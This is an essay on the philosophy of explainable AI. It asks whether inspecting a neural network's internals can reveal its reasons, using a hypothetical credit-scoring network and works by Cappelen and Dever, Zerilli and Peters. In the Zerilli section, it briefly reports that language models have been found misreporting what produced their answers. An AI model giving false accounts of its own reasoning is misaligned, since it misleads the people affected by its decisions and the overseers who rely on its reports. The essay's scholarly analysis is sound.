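# Can looking inside a neural network give us its reasons?

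## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence, usually shortened to XAI, is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them or have to live with the results. Much of its effort goes into neural networks, programs that get their abilities from examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote down. Some researchers explain a network from outside, by varying the input and recording how the output varies with it. Others take an internalist approach: they study the computation inside the network and try to explain the output from that. (Epistemologists and moral philosophers use "internalism" for unrelated doctrines.)

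In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) doubt that the internalist approach can deliver reasons. They write on the book's last page that it "will never lead to the space of reasons", Wilfrid Sellars's term for the domain in which people justify and challenge claims. Their claim depends on knowledge of a network's internal structure being irrelevant to explaining and justifying what the network does. They call that conclusion "exceedingly tempting" but don't quite assert it.

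In their running example, a woman called Lucie applies online for a mortgage. She gives the bank her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts, and within minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, on a scale from 1 to 1000. No human is directly involved. A neural network called SmartCredit produces the score, and another component of the bank's software refuses the loan based on it.

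Lucie asks what the number means, and the bank answers that it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that, and the bank points to how the programmers trained SmartCredit on old credit cases. With different training data, the same program might have ended up predicting people's favourite films. The bank has trouble with her third question, which is what meaningful considerations led to the 550. She wants to know whether it was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows some fans of French film on Twitter. The bank lets her watch the whole calculation, which starts from a list of about 100,000 integers. She points to a number halfway down, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that there is no particular connection and that only the network as a whole means anything.

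At the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever turn to a separate question, whether the bank was right to refuse Lucie. They hold that she is entitled to a justifying reason for the rejection, but concede that their theory doesn't give her a way to get one.

### The space of reasons

The phrase comes from section 36 of Sellars's essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, in a passage reprinted as Sellars (1956), *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* Sellars asks there what it takes for someone who says "This is green" to express knowledge. He rejects what he calls the "thermometer view", that it is enough for the person to say so reliably when looking at green things in good light. A thermometer's reading also varies reliably with the temperature, but nobody thinks the thermometer knows how warm the room is.

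Sellars grants that reliability gives the report a kind of authority, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there. But he also requires, and treats as decisive, that the speaker recognise this authority. She has to know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things under standard conditions. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge therefore places it in "the logical space of reasons", where speakers back up their claims and can do so when asked, rather than describing it empirically. A child still learning her colours may make exactly the same sound as she will at twenty, but on this view the later utterance can express knowledge even if the earlier one does not.

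SmartCredit looks much like the thermometer, and would even if its scores were perfectly accurate. But knowledge is a demanding standard. Church (2006), in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, notes that Robert Brandom extended Sellars's point from knowing to believing and to applying concepts at all, so a system might be partly in the space of reasons without knowing anything.

John McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with what he calls the "realm of law". In *Reason and Nature*, McDowell (2000) describes two ways of understanding something. The first is to relate it to the considerations for and against it, which is how people ordinarily make sense of each other's behaviour. The second is the method of the natural sciences, such as showing that it fits a lawlike generalisation. If a woman runs out of a building, we can explain this in the first way by pointing to the smoke in the corridor,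 or in the second by describing the physiology of her nerves and muscles.

A network's weights and calculations belong to the realm of law, but it doesn't follow that studying them can't reveal reasons, and McDowell himself supplies some of the grounds for saying so. He says an occurrence conforms to law "under a description", which leaves open, at least formally, that the same occurrence also has a description in terms of reasons. He is uneasy about how far this goes. If every human action is a case of some law under one description, he wonders how a second description could make it free. He also came to regard his original contrast between law and reasons as too "monolithic". Subsumption under law is a poor fit for a dog chasing a squirrel, yet the dog is not responding to reasons in the sense that interests him. If dogs fall somewhere between the two, a neural network might conceivably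 do so too.

Church challenges McDowell's distinction more strongly. The fact that a flame is growing is related by natural laws to heat and oxygen, and it also gives an onlooker reason to believe that the flame is growing. She concludes that one fact can belong to both domains, and that McDowell's sharp line between them does not hold for much of what people perceive. If she is right, it is misleading to think of a "space" as a closed-off region. A causal description of SmartCredit does not justify anything, but the state it describes may still have a place in a justification.

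### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" has at least three uses that matter here, and someone arguing about networks can switch between them without anybody noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the three, and its example of a tax on sugary drinks can illustrate each of them.

Suppose that a government taxes sugary drinks and that the tax will reduce child obesity. This is a normative reason for the tax: a consideration that counts in its favour, whatever went on in the ministers' heads. Suppose, though, that the ministers voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. That the tax would help their company is their motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which they acted. Cappelen and Dever add a twist, in which an election had filled the legislature with shareholders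 of this kind. The election result helps to explain why the tax passed, and no minister took it to be a point in the tax's favour. It is an explanatory reason only. (Cappelen and Dever file it under motivating reasons on a rough first pass, though they say they sympathise with philosophers who keep the two apart.)

A minister who said on television that the government had acted to protect children would be citing a good normative reason, since the obesity figures are real and the tax may well be right. But his explanation would be false, because those figures are not why he voted for it.

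A normative reason can also be outweighed by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke, where the fact that it is funny counts in favour of telling it and the fact that it will embarrass someone counts against. So a justification, which shows that a decision is right or acceptable by some standard, usually takes more than naming one consideration in the decision's favour. Lucie's late payments may count against her, but ten years of punctual payments since then may outweigh them.

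Every number in SmartCredit's calculation is part of why the output was 550, so explanatory reasons are plentiful and mostly useless. Any normative reasons for refusing the loan lie in facts about Lucie and about lending. The concept of a motivating reason may not apply to SmartCredit, because the definition requires an agent who takes a consideration to favour something, and SmartCredit may not be one. The term *operative consideration* leaves that question open. It means the content-bearing internal factor that actually produced an output. If information about Lucie's late payments lowered her score to 550, then her having paid late is the operative consideration, whether or not it was SmartCredit's *reason*.

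### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network consists of small units, called neurons, in layers. In the simplest standard design, each neuron takes in the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ puts out

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

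where b is a constant and f might, for example, turn every negative total into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. SmartCredit has 10 layers of 128 neurons, with a connection from every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights on connections. (The neurons in the story are more elaborate and put out whole lists of numbers.)

The network's weights are the same for every applicant, but its activations also depend on the input, so they differ from one applicant to the next. The 13,483 that Lucie pointed to is an activation. The weights are set by training. The program runs on an old case, the programmers compare its output with the score that a human credit assessor once gave, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated across millions of cases. Because the training target was the assessors'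 scores and not whether the borrowers repaid, a network that matched it perfectly would reproduce the assessors' mistakes along with their insights.

Many researchers would agree with the bank that a single neuron often has no particular meaning. They look for *features* instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe features as the variables that matter in a model's computation. They say that features are generally neither neurons nor weights, and that researchers have to posit them and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. A feature is often a pattern of activation across many neurons. A *circuit* is a group of features or neurons, along with the weighted connections between them, that together carry out a step in the computation, such as counting late payments from a list of payment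 dates and due dates.

This better explains why the bank's tour didn't satisfy Lucie. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the implementation of a computation (here, the multiplying and adding) and its algorithm, which is the representations it works on and the procedure it applies to them. At the level of implementation, there is almost nothing left to discover about a neural network, because anyone with the file can read every number exactly. Lucie saw all of that, but her third question was about the algorithm.

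Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to answer questions of that sort by finding a network's internal parts and their causal roles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four conditions on its explanations:

- They are *model-level*, about the network itself and not the software around it. Lucie's 550 is within range. The cutoff that turned 550 into a refusal sits in another component, so no study of SmartCredit alone will fully explain why she has no mortgage.
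- They are *ontic*: they cite things really present in the network, as opposed to a convenient fiction that happens to help with prediction.
- They are *causal-mechanistic*, tracing the steps from input to output without gaps. A correlation does not qualify. Nor does an explanation by purpose, such as the statement that the heart is for pumping blood.
- They are *falsifiable*, so an experiment could show them to be wrong.

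Other philosophers expect a lot from the programme. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook expect it to show how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires this understanding and that piecemeal XAI methods don't provide it. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Marcin Rabiza expects researchers to take a network apart, find what each component does, and combine the findings into an account of how the system reaches its decisions. Neither expectation concerns whether the decisions are good.

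The main experimental tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal state and observes the effect on the output. Suppose someone suspects that a pattern of activation in SmartCredit carries information about late payments. The researcher first checks whether a small separate program, called a probe, can detect late payments from the pattern. Success would be weak evidence, since a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. So the researcher erases the information from the activations and reruns the case. If scores then stop tracking late payments, the network was using the pattern. In a third test, the researcher copies the pattern from an applicant who often paid late into the run of one who never did. If the second applicant's score falls as though she had paid late too, the researcher has made the network misrepresent her. Ayonrinde and Jaburi,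 who take these three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

They also insist on a stricter standard than getting the outputs right. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. Suppose a ten-line formula, using only income and payment history, reproduces every score SmartCredit has ever given. If SmartCredit computes those scores from Twitter follows that correlate with income and payment history, the formula is behaviourally faithful on those cases but gives a false account of how the scores were produced.

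At one point Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a network's internal mechanisms contain "the reason that a model makes a prediction". This is hard to dispute if "reason" means an explanatory reason, but Cappelen and Dever were asking for something else.

### What "reaching" the space of reasons could mean

Whether inspection can reach the space of reasons depends on what reaching it means. On the most modest reading, inspection does this if it tells us what a network's internal states are about, for example that one pattern stands for late payments and another for income. Cappelen and Dever think nothing can be a reason unless it has content in this sense, and they deny that inspection can tell us even this much, because they are content externalists. They hold that what a state is about depends on its history and surroundings, such as SmartCredit's training and its role in a bank, as well as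 on its inner structure.

One could instead ask for the operative consideration, as Lucie in effect does in her third question. Or one could ask for a justification, which would show that 550 was the right score for her or that refusing her was acceptable. Finding out what a pattern stands for does not provide either of these. A researcher might establish that a pattern stands for late payments and then find that erasing it doesn't change the score. She might also establish that late payments produced the score and still not know whether ten-year-old late payments should keep anyone from getting a house.

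Doubts about inspection also vary in strength. The *insufficiency claim* is that inspecting a network cannot by itself yield a justification. The much stronger *irrelevance claim* is that inspection has no bearing on reasons or justification. The *constraint claim* opposes the irrelevance claim and holds that a network's internal structure rules out some explanations of its output, including some that sound reasonable.

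Accepting the insufficiency claim, even as obvious, does not settle the constraint claim, as Lucie's case shows. Suppose the bank tells her that SmartCredit marked her down for her late payments, which sounds sensible. Researchers erase the information about late payments from the activations, check that no second copy of it survives elsewhere in the network, and rerun her application. The score is still 550. When they erase the information about French film, it rises to 700. Inspection has refuted the bank's explanation, but these results don't show whether Lucie deserves a 700. To judge that, someone would need to know what credit scores are supposed to measure, how people like Lucie repay, and which facts a lender may fairly use.

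The insufficiency claim is that no set of findings about the inside of the network entails, without further premises, that the output is right. The constraint claim is that some findings entail that some explanation is false. These two claims can both be true. The irrelevance claim conflicts with the constraint claim, at least if a false account of why the bank's system marked Lucie down is a defect in the reasons the bank has given her. The irrelevance claim also implies the insufficiency claim but is not implied by it.

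The bank could instead stop explaining what SmartCredit did and say only that applicants with late payments default more often, so it was right to refuse Lucie. That statement makes no claim about the inside of the network, so no intervention on the network could refute it. Evidence about the network's internal structure can refute an explanation of how a score arose, but it can refute a justification only if the justification depends on such an explanation. A defender of the irrelevance claim will say that good justifications never need to depend on one.

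Cappelen and Dever need this stronger position to support their "never." They base it on the fact that people have explained and justified their decisions to one another for a very long time while knowing nothing about the neural networks in their heads.

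## The argument from how people give reasons

Cappelen and Dever's case against the internalist approach takes up less than a page, and most of it is about people. In steps, it runs:

1. People explain and justify decisions, their own and each other's, without relying on any knowledge of the computational structure of their brains.
2. So explaining and justifying decisions does not require such knowledge.
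3. So such knowledge is irrelevant to explaining and justifying decisions.
4. So it is a mistake to try to make AI explainable by studying the computation inside a network, and the attempt will never lead to the space of reasons.

Cappelen and Dever call the observation about people "indisputable" and take it to show that knowledge of internal structure is unnecessary. They are tempted by the conclusion in the third step but don't quite assert it, and they introduce the attack on internalism with the words "If so". Their "never" would follow if that conclusion were true, so someone who thinks the conclusion is false can still agree with everything they commit themselves to.

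It is hard to deny that people can explain their actions without knowing how the brain works. Aristotle thought the brain's job was to cool the blood, and he still wrote one of the best accounts of deliberation. But Cappelen and Dever say that human explanation "succeeds" without knowledge of the brain, and that could mean two things. If a man tells his wife that he sold the car because it was unreliable, he may have succeeded in giving her a good reason for selling a car, or in telling her why he sold it. Everyday life shows that people constantly give each other reasons they find acceptable, but not how often those reasons are the true ones.

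The argument also assumes that what works between people will work on machines. People can find out what moved someone without brain science because they can ask, watch what the person does over many years, and draw on having much the same fears and appetites themselves. A doctor can ask a six-year-old with a stomach ache where it hurts, but a vet may have to scan the dog. SmartCredit can't answer Lucie's follow-up questions. Cappelen and Dever themselves stress that neural networks differ from people in their physical make-up, abilities and histories, and say that the aliens of science fiction are tame by comparison. If so, a method that works between people might well not work on SmartCredit.

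### From unnecessary to irrelevant

Even for people, "unnecessary" does not imply "irrelevant". Courts convicted and acquitted defendants for centuries before anyone could test DNA, so DNA evidence is unnecessary for establishing guilt, but it is clearly relevant. A test can refute an account the jury had found convincing by showing that the blood on the shirt came from somebody else, though it can't show whether the killing was murder or self-defence. Someone who accepts both the insufficiency claim and the constraint claim thinks that looking inside a network is similar.

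Cappelen and Dever could reply that facts about the brain are different because nobody offers them *as* reasons. A parole officer says that the prisoner behaved well, not that certain neurons fired. This is true, and it supports the narrower conclusion that facts about internal computation don't justify a decision. But a fact that isn't a reason can still be evidence about which reason led to the decision. If the ministers who taxed sugary drinks had spent the week before the vote emailing each other about the price of their shares, the emails would be strong evidence that the ministers weren't thinking about child obesity, though not a reason for or against the tax.

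One could also reply that facts about the brain add nothing once we know what someone says and does, which would make them irrelevant in practice, if not in principle. Whether this is true depends on how accurate people's accounts of themselves are. If those accounts were nearly always right, we would learn little about people's reasons from brain scans, but the more often they are wrong, the more there is left to find out.

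Cappelen and Dever also argue for their conclusion from their content externalism, and this argument doesn't depend on the observation about human practice.

Researchers can put behaviour first and still inspect a model's internals, as Friedman and Duede (2026) do in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They discuss how one might tell whether a language model believes something or merely accepts it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. For example, a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the evidence and the practical stakes and watching what the agent does, since acceptance shifts with the stakes and belief isn't supposed to. A probe that can read off from a model's activations whether it treats a sentence as true is too coarse to make this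 distinction. For similar reasons, Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect internal access "may not be necessary or sufficient" for telling whether a language model has desires. Yet they recommend combining mechanistic tools with tests of behaviour in many settings, so they evidently think internal access can still be useful.

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski gives less weight to behaviour. He criticises a study of GPT's intelligence by Microsoft engineers, calling their black-box approach "wrongheaded". He wants researchers to find out what the model's activations and weights represent and which algorithms they implement.

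### Their later view

Since 2021, Cappelen and Dever have changed their view of AI systems much more than their view of the method. In *Making AI Intelligible* they set aside whether computers can think, and remarked in a footnote that AI presumably lacks mental states. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which understands questions and has beliefs and desires. They also reply to the objection that it cannot know anything because it lacks justification. They hold that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. On this view, some AI systems do have a place in the space of reasons.

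They arrive at it from high-level observations, such as that someone asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and it understood the question. They remain sceptical about looking inside. One section is headed "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", which is blunter than anything in the earlier book and lacks that book's hedges, "tempting" and "If so". But this claim is about discovering mental states. Someone could accept it and still reject the claim that internal structure is irrelevant to whether an explanation is true or a decision justified.

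The new book also contains an argument that is in tension with irrelevance. Cappelen and Dever criticise people who describe how a language model predicts text and conclude that it is "just" autocomplete. They reply that a van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil and is still an artistic treasure. They seem right that a low-level description can leave out what matters most. But low-level facts can still help answer higher-level questions, such as who painted a picture. If a chemist finds that one of its pigments first went on sale in 1920, the painter wasn't van Gogh, who died in 1890.

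### Zerilli's parity argument

If SmartCredit can't explain itself in conversation, we need another way to explain its decisions. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, proposes that we explain such a system as we would a person, by describing what it in effect believes and wants. His conclusion is more modest than the irrelevance claim. He thinks people can often, but not always, assess whether an automated decision is justified without a full or even realistic account of the network's workings.

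Zerilli's first argument, from parity, is that when an institution gives a machine a human's job, and the job involves deciding about people's rights or interests, we should presume that the same standards of explanation apply to both. Other considerations can override this presumption. It has some support, because the human brain is no easier to follow than a network. David Marr had distinguished phenomena that we can explain by systematically analysing the task from those that depend on many processes acting at once, whose interaction is its own simplest description. Zerilli puts both deep networks and human practical reasoning in the second group. He and several colleagues had already argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions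 are.

He illustrates the human standard with a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan every member's brain at crucial moments before the vote and publish the images. Or it could say that most members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so. Nobody would prefer the scans, because they would obscure the rationale with detail, and a resident who wants to object to the ban needs to know the rationale.

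His treatment of beliefs and desires draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's move, one could in principle calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the *physical stance*, or work through the program's code, which he calls taking the *design stance*. Both would take far too long. A human opponent instead takes the *intentional stance* by treating the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. If it has 20 or 30 legal moves, she can rank them from wisest to most foolish and expect it to choose one of the top four or so, without knowing anything about its hardware.

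The same ranking explains the move afterwards. Someone who knows some chess can judge the move once she learns that the computer moved its knight because that move ranked above the alternatives. Zerilli thinks we needn't settle what beliefs ultimately are if something in the system plays the part that beliefs play in predicting people, and if treating the system as having beliefs is useful. He doesn't claim that the computer literally has beliefs, but he doesn't think the word is a mere figure of speech either.

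He then applies this to parole, using a network from the criminologist Turgut Ozkan. The network takes 80 facts about a prisoner, passes them through hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons, and classifies him as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Zerilli treats those 80 facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner. The network also has generalisations, learned in training and spread across its weights. Zerilli imagines three: a prisoner is high-risk if his offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and he is over 21, high-risk if he has more than a certain number of previous episodes, and low-risk if he has behaved well in prison. Anyone who knows this can predict that the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence as low-risk. The desire Zerilli attributes to the network is simply to assign risk scores.

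Such a list can also show that a decision is unjustified. If the network treats a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and his brother's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality, the prisoner has enough to challenge his score in court without the weights. Zerilli adds that the list doesn't justify anything by itself. A reader also needs to know the standards of the field, such as what counts as fair sentencing or prudent lending.

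He asks that an explanation be brief and meaningful in the way that talk of beliefs and desires is. He also asks that it track the system's behaviour, meaning that people can use it to predict outputs from inputs much better than chance. He suggests that it should help people predict at least as well as the explanations human decision-makers give.

His argument is most open to attack on the tracking requirement. Zerilli says that to call an action justified we must know why it was done, and that this means knowing which factors were really operative. He relies on prediction to verify this, but prediction is a poor check when several factors are correlated. In his own example, a parole model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, but never receives race as an input. Someone explains a high score by citing the prisoner's race. Zerilli concedes that this explanation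 is "in some measure misleading", yet considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores. A prisoner who relied on it would complain in court that the model had used his race, and the prison service would truthfully reply that it hadn't.

One of his supporting cases has the same weakness. He cites work by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on a risk tool that uses 137 variables as evidence that one can predict the tool's output from age and previous convictions alone. But Dressel and Farid showed that a formula with those two variables forecast *reoffending* about as well as the tool did. A formula can be as accurate as the tool and still disagree with it about many prisoners.

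In Zerilli's favour, factors that go together can often be separated without looking inside the network. He describes an experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues on a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. They used a method called LIME, which varies parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around that one case. This was enough to show that the network relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it, and snow is plainly a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. Outside methods are less reliable when there is no single factor to vary. If a network forms a proxy for race from postcodes, names and schools, changing any one of them may barely affect the output, and the intermediate pattern of activation may be the best place to look.

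Zerilli also assumes good faith. A human parole officer may have a secret connection to a prisoner, so that his decisions make no sense until someone discovers his real motive. Zerilli says that supervised systems, which learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". This is plausible for a network whose only output is a risk score. But it doesn't settle much about the explanation the prisoner receives, because the institution or a separate program wrote that. Similarly, a bank may have a motive to hide the role of French film in a credit decision, even if SmartCredit has no motives. The assumption also doesn't carry over to language models that write their own explanations. Researchers have found these models misreporting what produced their answers, though a false report needn't come from a wish to deceive.

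He lists several situations in which people should examine a system's inner workings. The clearest is when the explanation fails to predict what the system does. Another is when the system is so simple that its workings hardly amount to a decision. A third is when the system malfunctions, because engineers have to know how it works to repair or control it. Kästner and Crook (2024) would say the same of anyone who wants the system to be safe.

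Zerilli's remaining exception concerns correlations that nobody understands, but it supports inspection less than it seems to. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively as soon as they arrived. A doctor who knew only that the system counted asthma in a patient's favour might have sent the wrong people home. She needed to know how hospitals treated asthmatics, and even a perfect map of the network wouldn't have shown her that. Zerilli acknowledges that even a rich account of a system may leave a reviewer unable to say whether its recommendation was justified, which is the insufficiency claim.

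### How well people explain themselves

Zerilli's standard is that explanations of machines should be no worse than the ones people give, so it matters how good people's explanations are. Psychologists have been finding serious flaws in them for half a century.

The best-known paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent.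 On average, such cues raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they apply a theory about what would plausibly lead someone to it, and an observer with the same theory would give the same answer.

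Critics soon questioned how much the studies show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the experimenters learned about the effects by comparing groups. A student who saw the word "ocean" couldn't know what she would have said without it, so it seems harsh to blame her introspection. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that position probably didn't directly influence the shoppers' choices. If a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and tends to favour the latest pair when she can't find a difference, she is responding to the order in which she saw them, and she may be right to deny choosing by position.

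Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got around the difficulty of establishing the true cause by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. He then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed on the spot in only 13 per cent of the switched trials, and in no more than 26 per cent counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Their explanations were about as specific and confident as those for their real choices, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the substitute had.

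This *choice blindness* shows that people can sincerely give a reason they cannot have acted on. It doesn't show how often they do so without such a trick, since nobody asked these participants why they had chosen the original face. They were also comparing strangers' faces in seconds, a very different task from writing up a parole board's decision. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who first helped participants retrace how they had made their choice. Participants then detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases, so people evidently know more about their choices than they say when simply asked.

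If Cappelen and Dever mean only that people exchange reasons without knowing how their brains compute, these experiments are consistent with their premise. They even add examples of it, since the participants gave reasons fluently throughout. The psychologists caught the errors by rearranging stockings and swapping photographs, without examining anyone's brain. This suggests that people can correct mistaken explanations, as well as give them, without neuroscience.

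The experiments weaken the argument more if its premise is that people give *true* explanations of what moved them. That premise holds only some of the time, and facts the chooser couldn't report about how she came to choose can show that her account is false. It would be odd to grant this and still call all such facts irrelevant to explaining decisions. Justifications are less affected. Being the best-known brand is a reason, good or bad, to name a detergent, whether or not the word "ocean" made the student think of it. But it doesn't fully explain why she named it.

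### What a person does after giving a reason

The philosopher Uwe Peters thinks that comparisons between human and machine opacity overlook how explaining ourselves affects what we do afterwards. He argues that people commit themselves to the reasons they report. A recruiter who says that she turned an applicant down for lack of experience has given her colleagues a standard to hold her to. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week, they will want to know why. Because she expects this, she will tend to make experience count in later decisions, even if it played no part in the one she was explaining. People thus regulate their own conduct by giving reasons, and the reasons they give can become true.

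Later work on choice blindness gives this some support. When experimenters showed participants the same faces again, those who had explained a switched choice tended to stick with the face they had defended. In a related experiment on political opinions, experimenters led participants to believe they had endorsed the opposite of what they had said. Some still held the new view a week later, and the effect was stronger in those who had given reasons for it.

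A program that explains a network after the fact does not influence the network's later decisions. Peters imagines a parole system that relies on ethnicity and an explainer that wrongly reports that it relies on age. Since age and ethnicity correlate, the explanation will predict many of the scores correctly, but it will keep getting the others wrong. A human official who cited age would be under pressure to start using it. An institution could force the network to follow the explainer's simpler account, but that account would then determine the scores, and the institution would lose the accuracy for which it bought the complicated network.

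Peters doesn't claim that people are always more transparent than machines. He accepts that weakness of will is an obstacle, and he knows of no experiment that compares how well human and machine explanations predict. Part of his case for human reliability is that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because people can notice an inconsistency only if they compare the decisions. A recruiter who rejects one inexperienced applicant in March and hires another in October may never be accused of it.

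The recruiter's commitment to her explanation can make it true of next year's applicants, but not of the man she has already turned down, who may have lost the job because of his accent. Her later consistency may even mislead him about why he was rejected, since it will look as though experience had been the reason all along.

Still, as Peters points out, people who accept each other's reasons without looking deeper rely on each other to live up to those reasons. SmartCredit doesn't adjust itself in this way, which counts against extending Cappelen and Dever's observation to networks and against Zerilli's presumption of parity. When the bank tells Lucie that her late payments lowered her score, SmartCredit will not start to weigh late payments more heavily to match the explanation. If the explanation is false, it will stay false until a programmer finds out and changes either the network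 or the explanation.

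## Whether internal structure settles what a network's states are about

Looking inside SmartCredit seems an obvious way to find out whether the bank's explanation of Lucie's score is false. Cappelen and Dever have a second argument against relying on it, which owes nothing to how people explain themselves:

1. Reasons have content, which means that they are about something.
2. Nobody can find out what a network's states are about from its internal computational structure.
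3. So nobody can find a network's reasons by inspecting that structure alone.

Their first premise is "Without content, there are no reasons". They think that for Lucie to get reasons, SmartCredit must have produced a claim about her to justify, and whatever justifies that claim must also be about something.

They admit in a footnote that this is controversial. Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon take normative reasons to be facts, and a fact isn't about anything. The fact that Lucie paid her card bill late is just something that happened. If Raz and Scanlon are right, any good reasons for refusing her lie in her financial history, whether or not SmartCredit represents them, and the first premise is false of those reasons.

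The premise is more plausible for operative considerations. Cappelen and Dever quote an example from Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's reason is a fact about Peter, but it could move John only because he knew about it, and his knowledge has content. Similarly, Lucie's late payments can be a consideration in SmartCredit's calculation only if some state of the network is about them. Otherwise they merely changed a number, as a power cut might have. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, because Lucie's third question is about operative considerations.

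### Twin Earth and arthritis

The second premise rests on content externalism, and the best-known argument for that view is a thought experiment Hilary Putnam published in 1975. It describes a distant planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him neuron for neuron, ignoring the water in their bodies. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, while his double is talking about XYZ. Nothing inside the two men accounts for this difference, so what their words refer to must depend partly on their surroundings.

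Tyler Burge extended the point to beliefs in 1979. A man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man had a false belief about arthritis. Suppose instead that his body had gone through exactly the same life in a community where doctors used the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His belief would have been true, and it wouldn't have been about arthritis.

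Some philosophers reply that Oscar and his double share a "narrow" content, roughly *the clear drinkable liquid around here*. Perhaps they do, but that content determines a particular liquid only when combined with facts about where each man lives.

Both stories show that the outside matters by varying it while the inside of a person stays fixed, so they can't show that the inside is irrelevant. Suppose two sisters grew up in the same house and speak the same language, and at breakfast one is thinking about water and the other about her mortgage. Their surroundings hardly differ, so most of the difference in what they're thinking about must be inside them. Cappelen and Dever allow for this when they introduce externalism, saying that a person's internal state "may do some of the work in fixing content". Externalism supports that statement, but not the claim they make by the end of the book,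 that content "can only be found by looking at external factors".

They compare content to the value of money. Someone who examined dollar bills and gold doubloons under a microscope would never discover what makes them valuable, because that depends on how people use them. This is right about what *makes* a banknote valuable, but structure can still be good evidence, as the pigment was in the case of the supposed van Gogh. A cashier, for example, checks a doubtful note by looking for the watermark.

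### Content from training, function and interpretation

Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on people, so they look for more general versions that could fit SmartCredit. They start with Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A stranger can then use "Feynman" to talk about Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist. SmartCredit had no naming ceremony, but its training rewarded it for matching people's labels of high and low risk. Cappelen and Dever propose that this is why its outputs are about being high risk.

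The proposal does not always settle what a network's outputs are about. Suppose that a programmer called Pat labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk by mistake. The outputs might be about the property Pat meant to mark, or about the property her "high risk" cases actually share, namely being either high risk or one of A, B and C.

They use function to explain what makes an output a claim that Lucie is high risk, rather than a mere pairing of Lucie with a property. They suggest that the output's function is to guide action, as when the bank's software refuses a loan because of it. They leave open where that function comes from, which could be the designers' purposes, something like the system's own survival, or the goals of the people and the system taken together.

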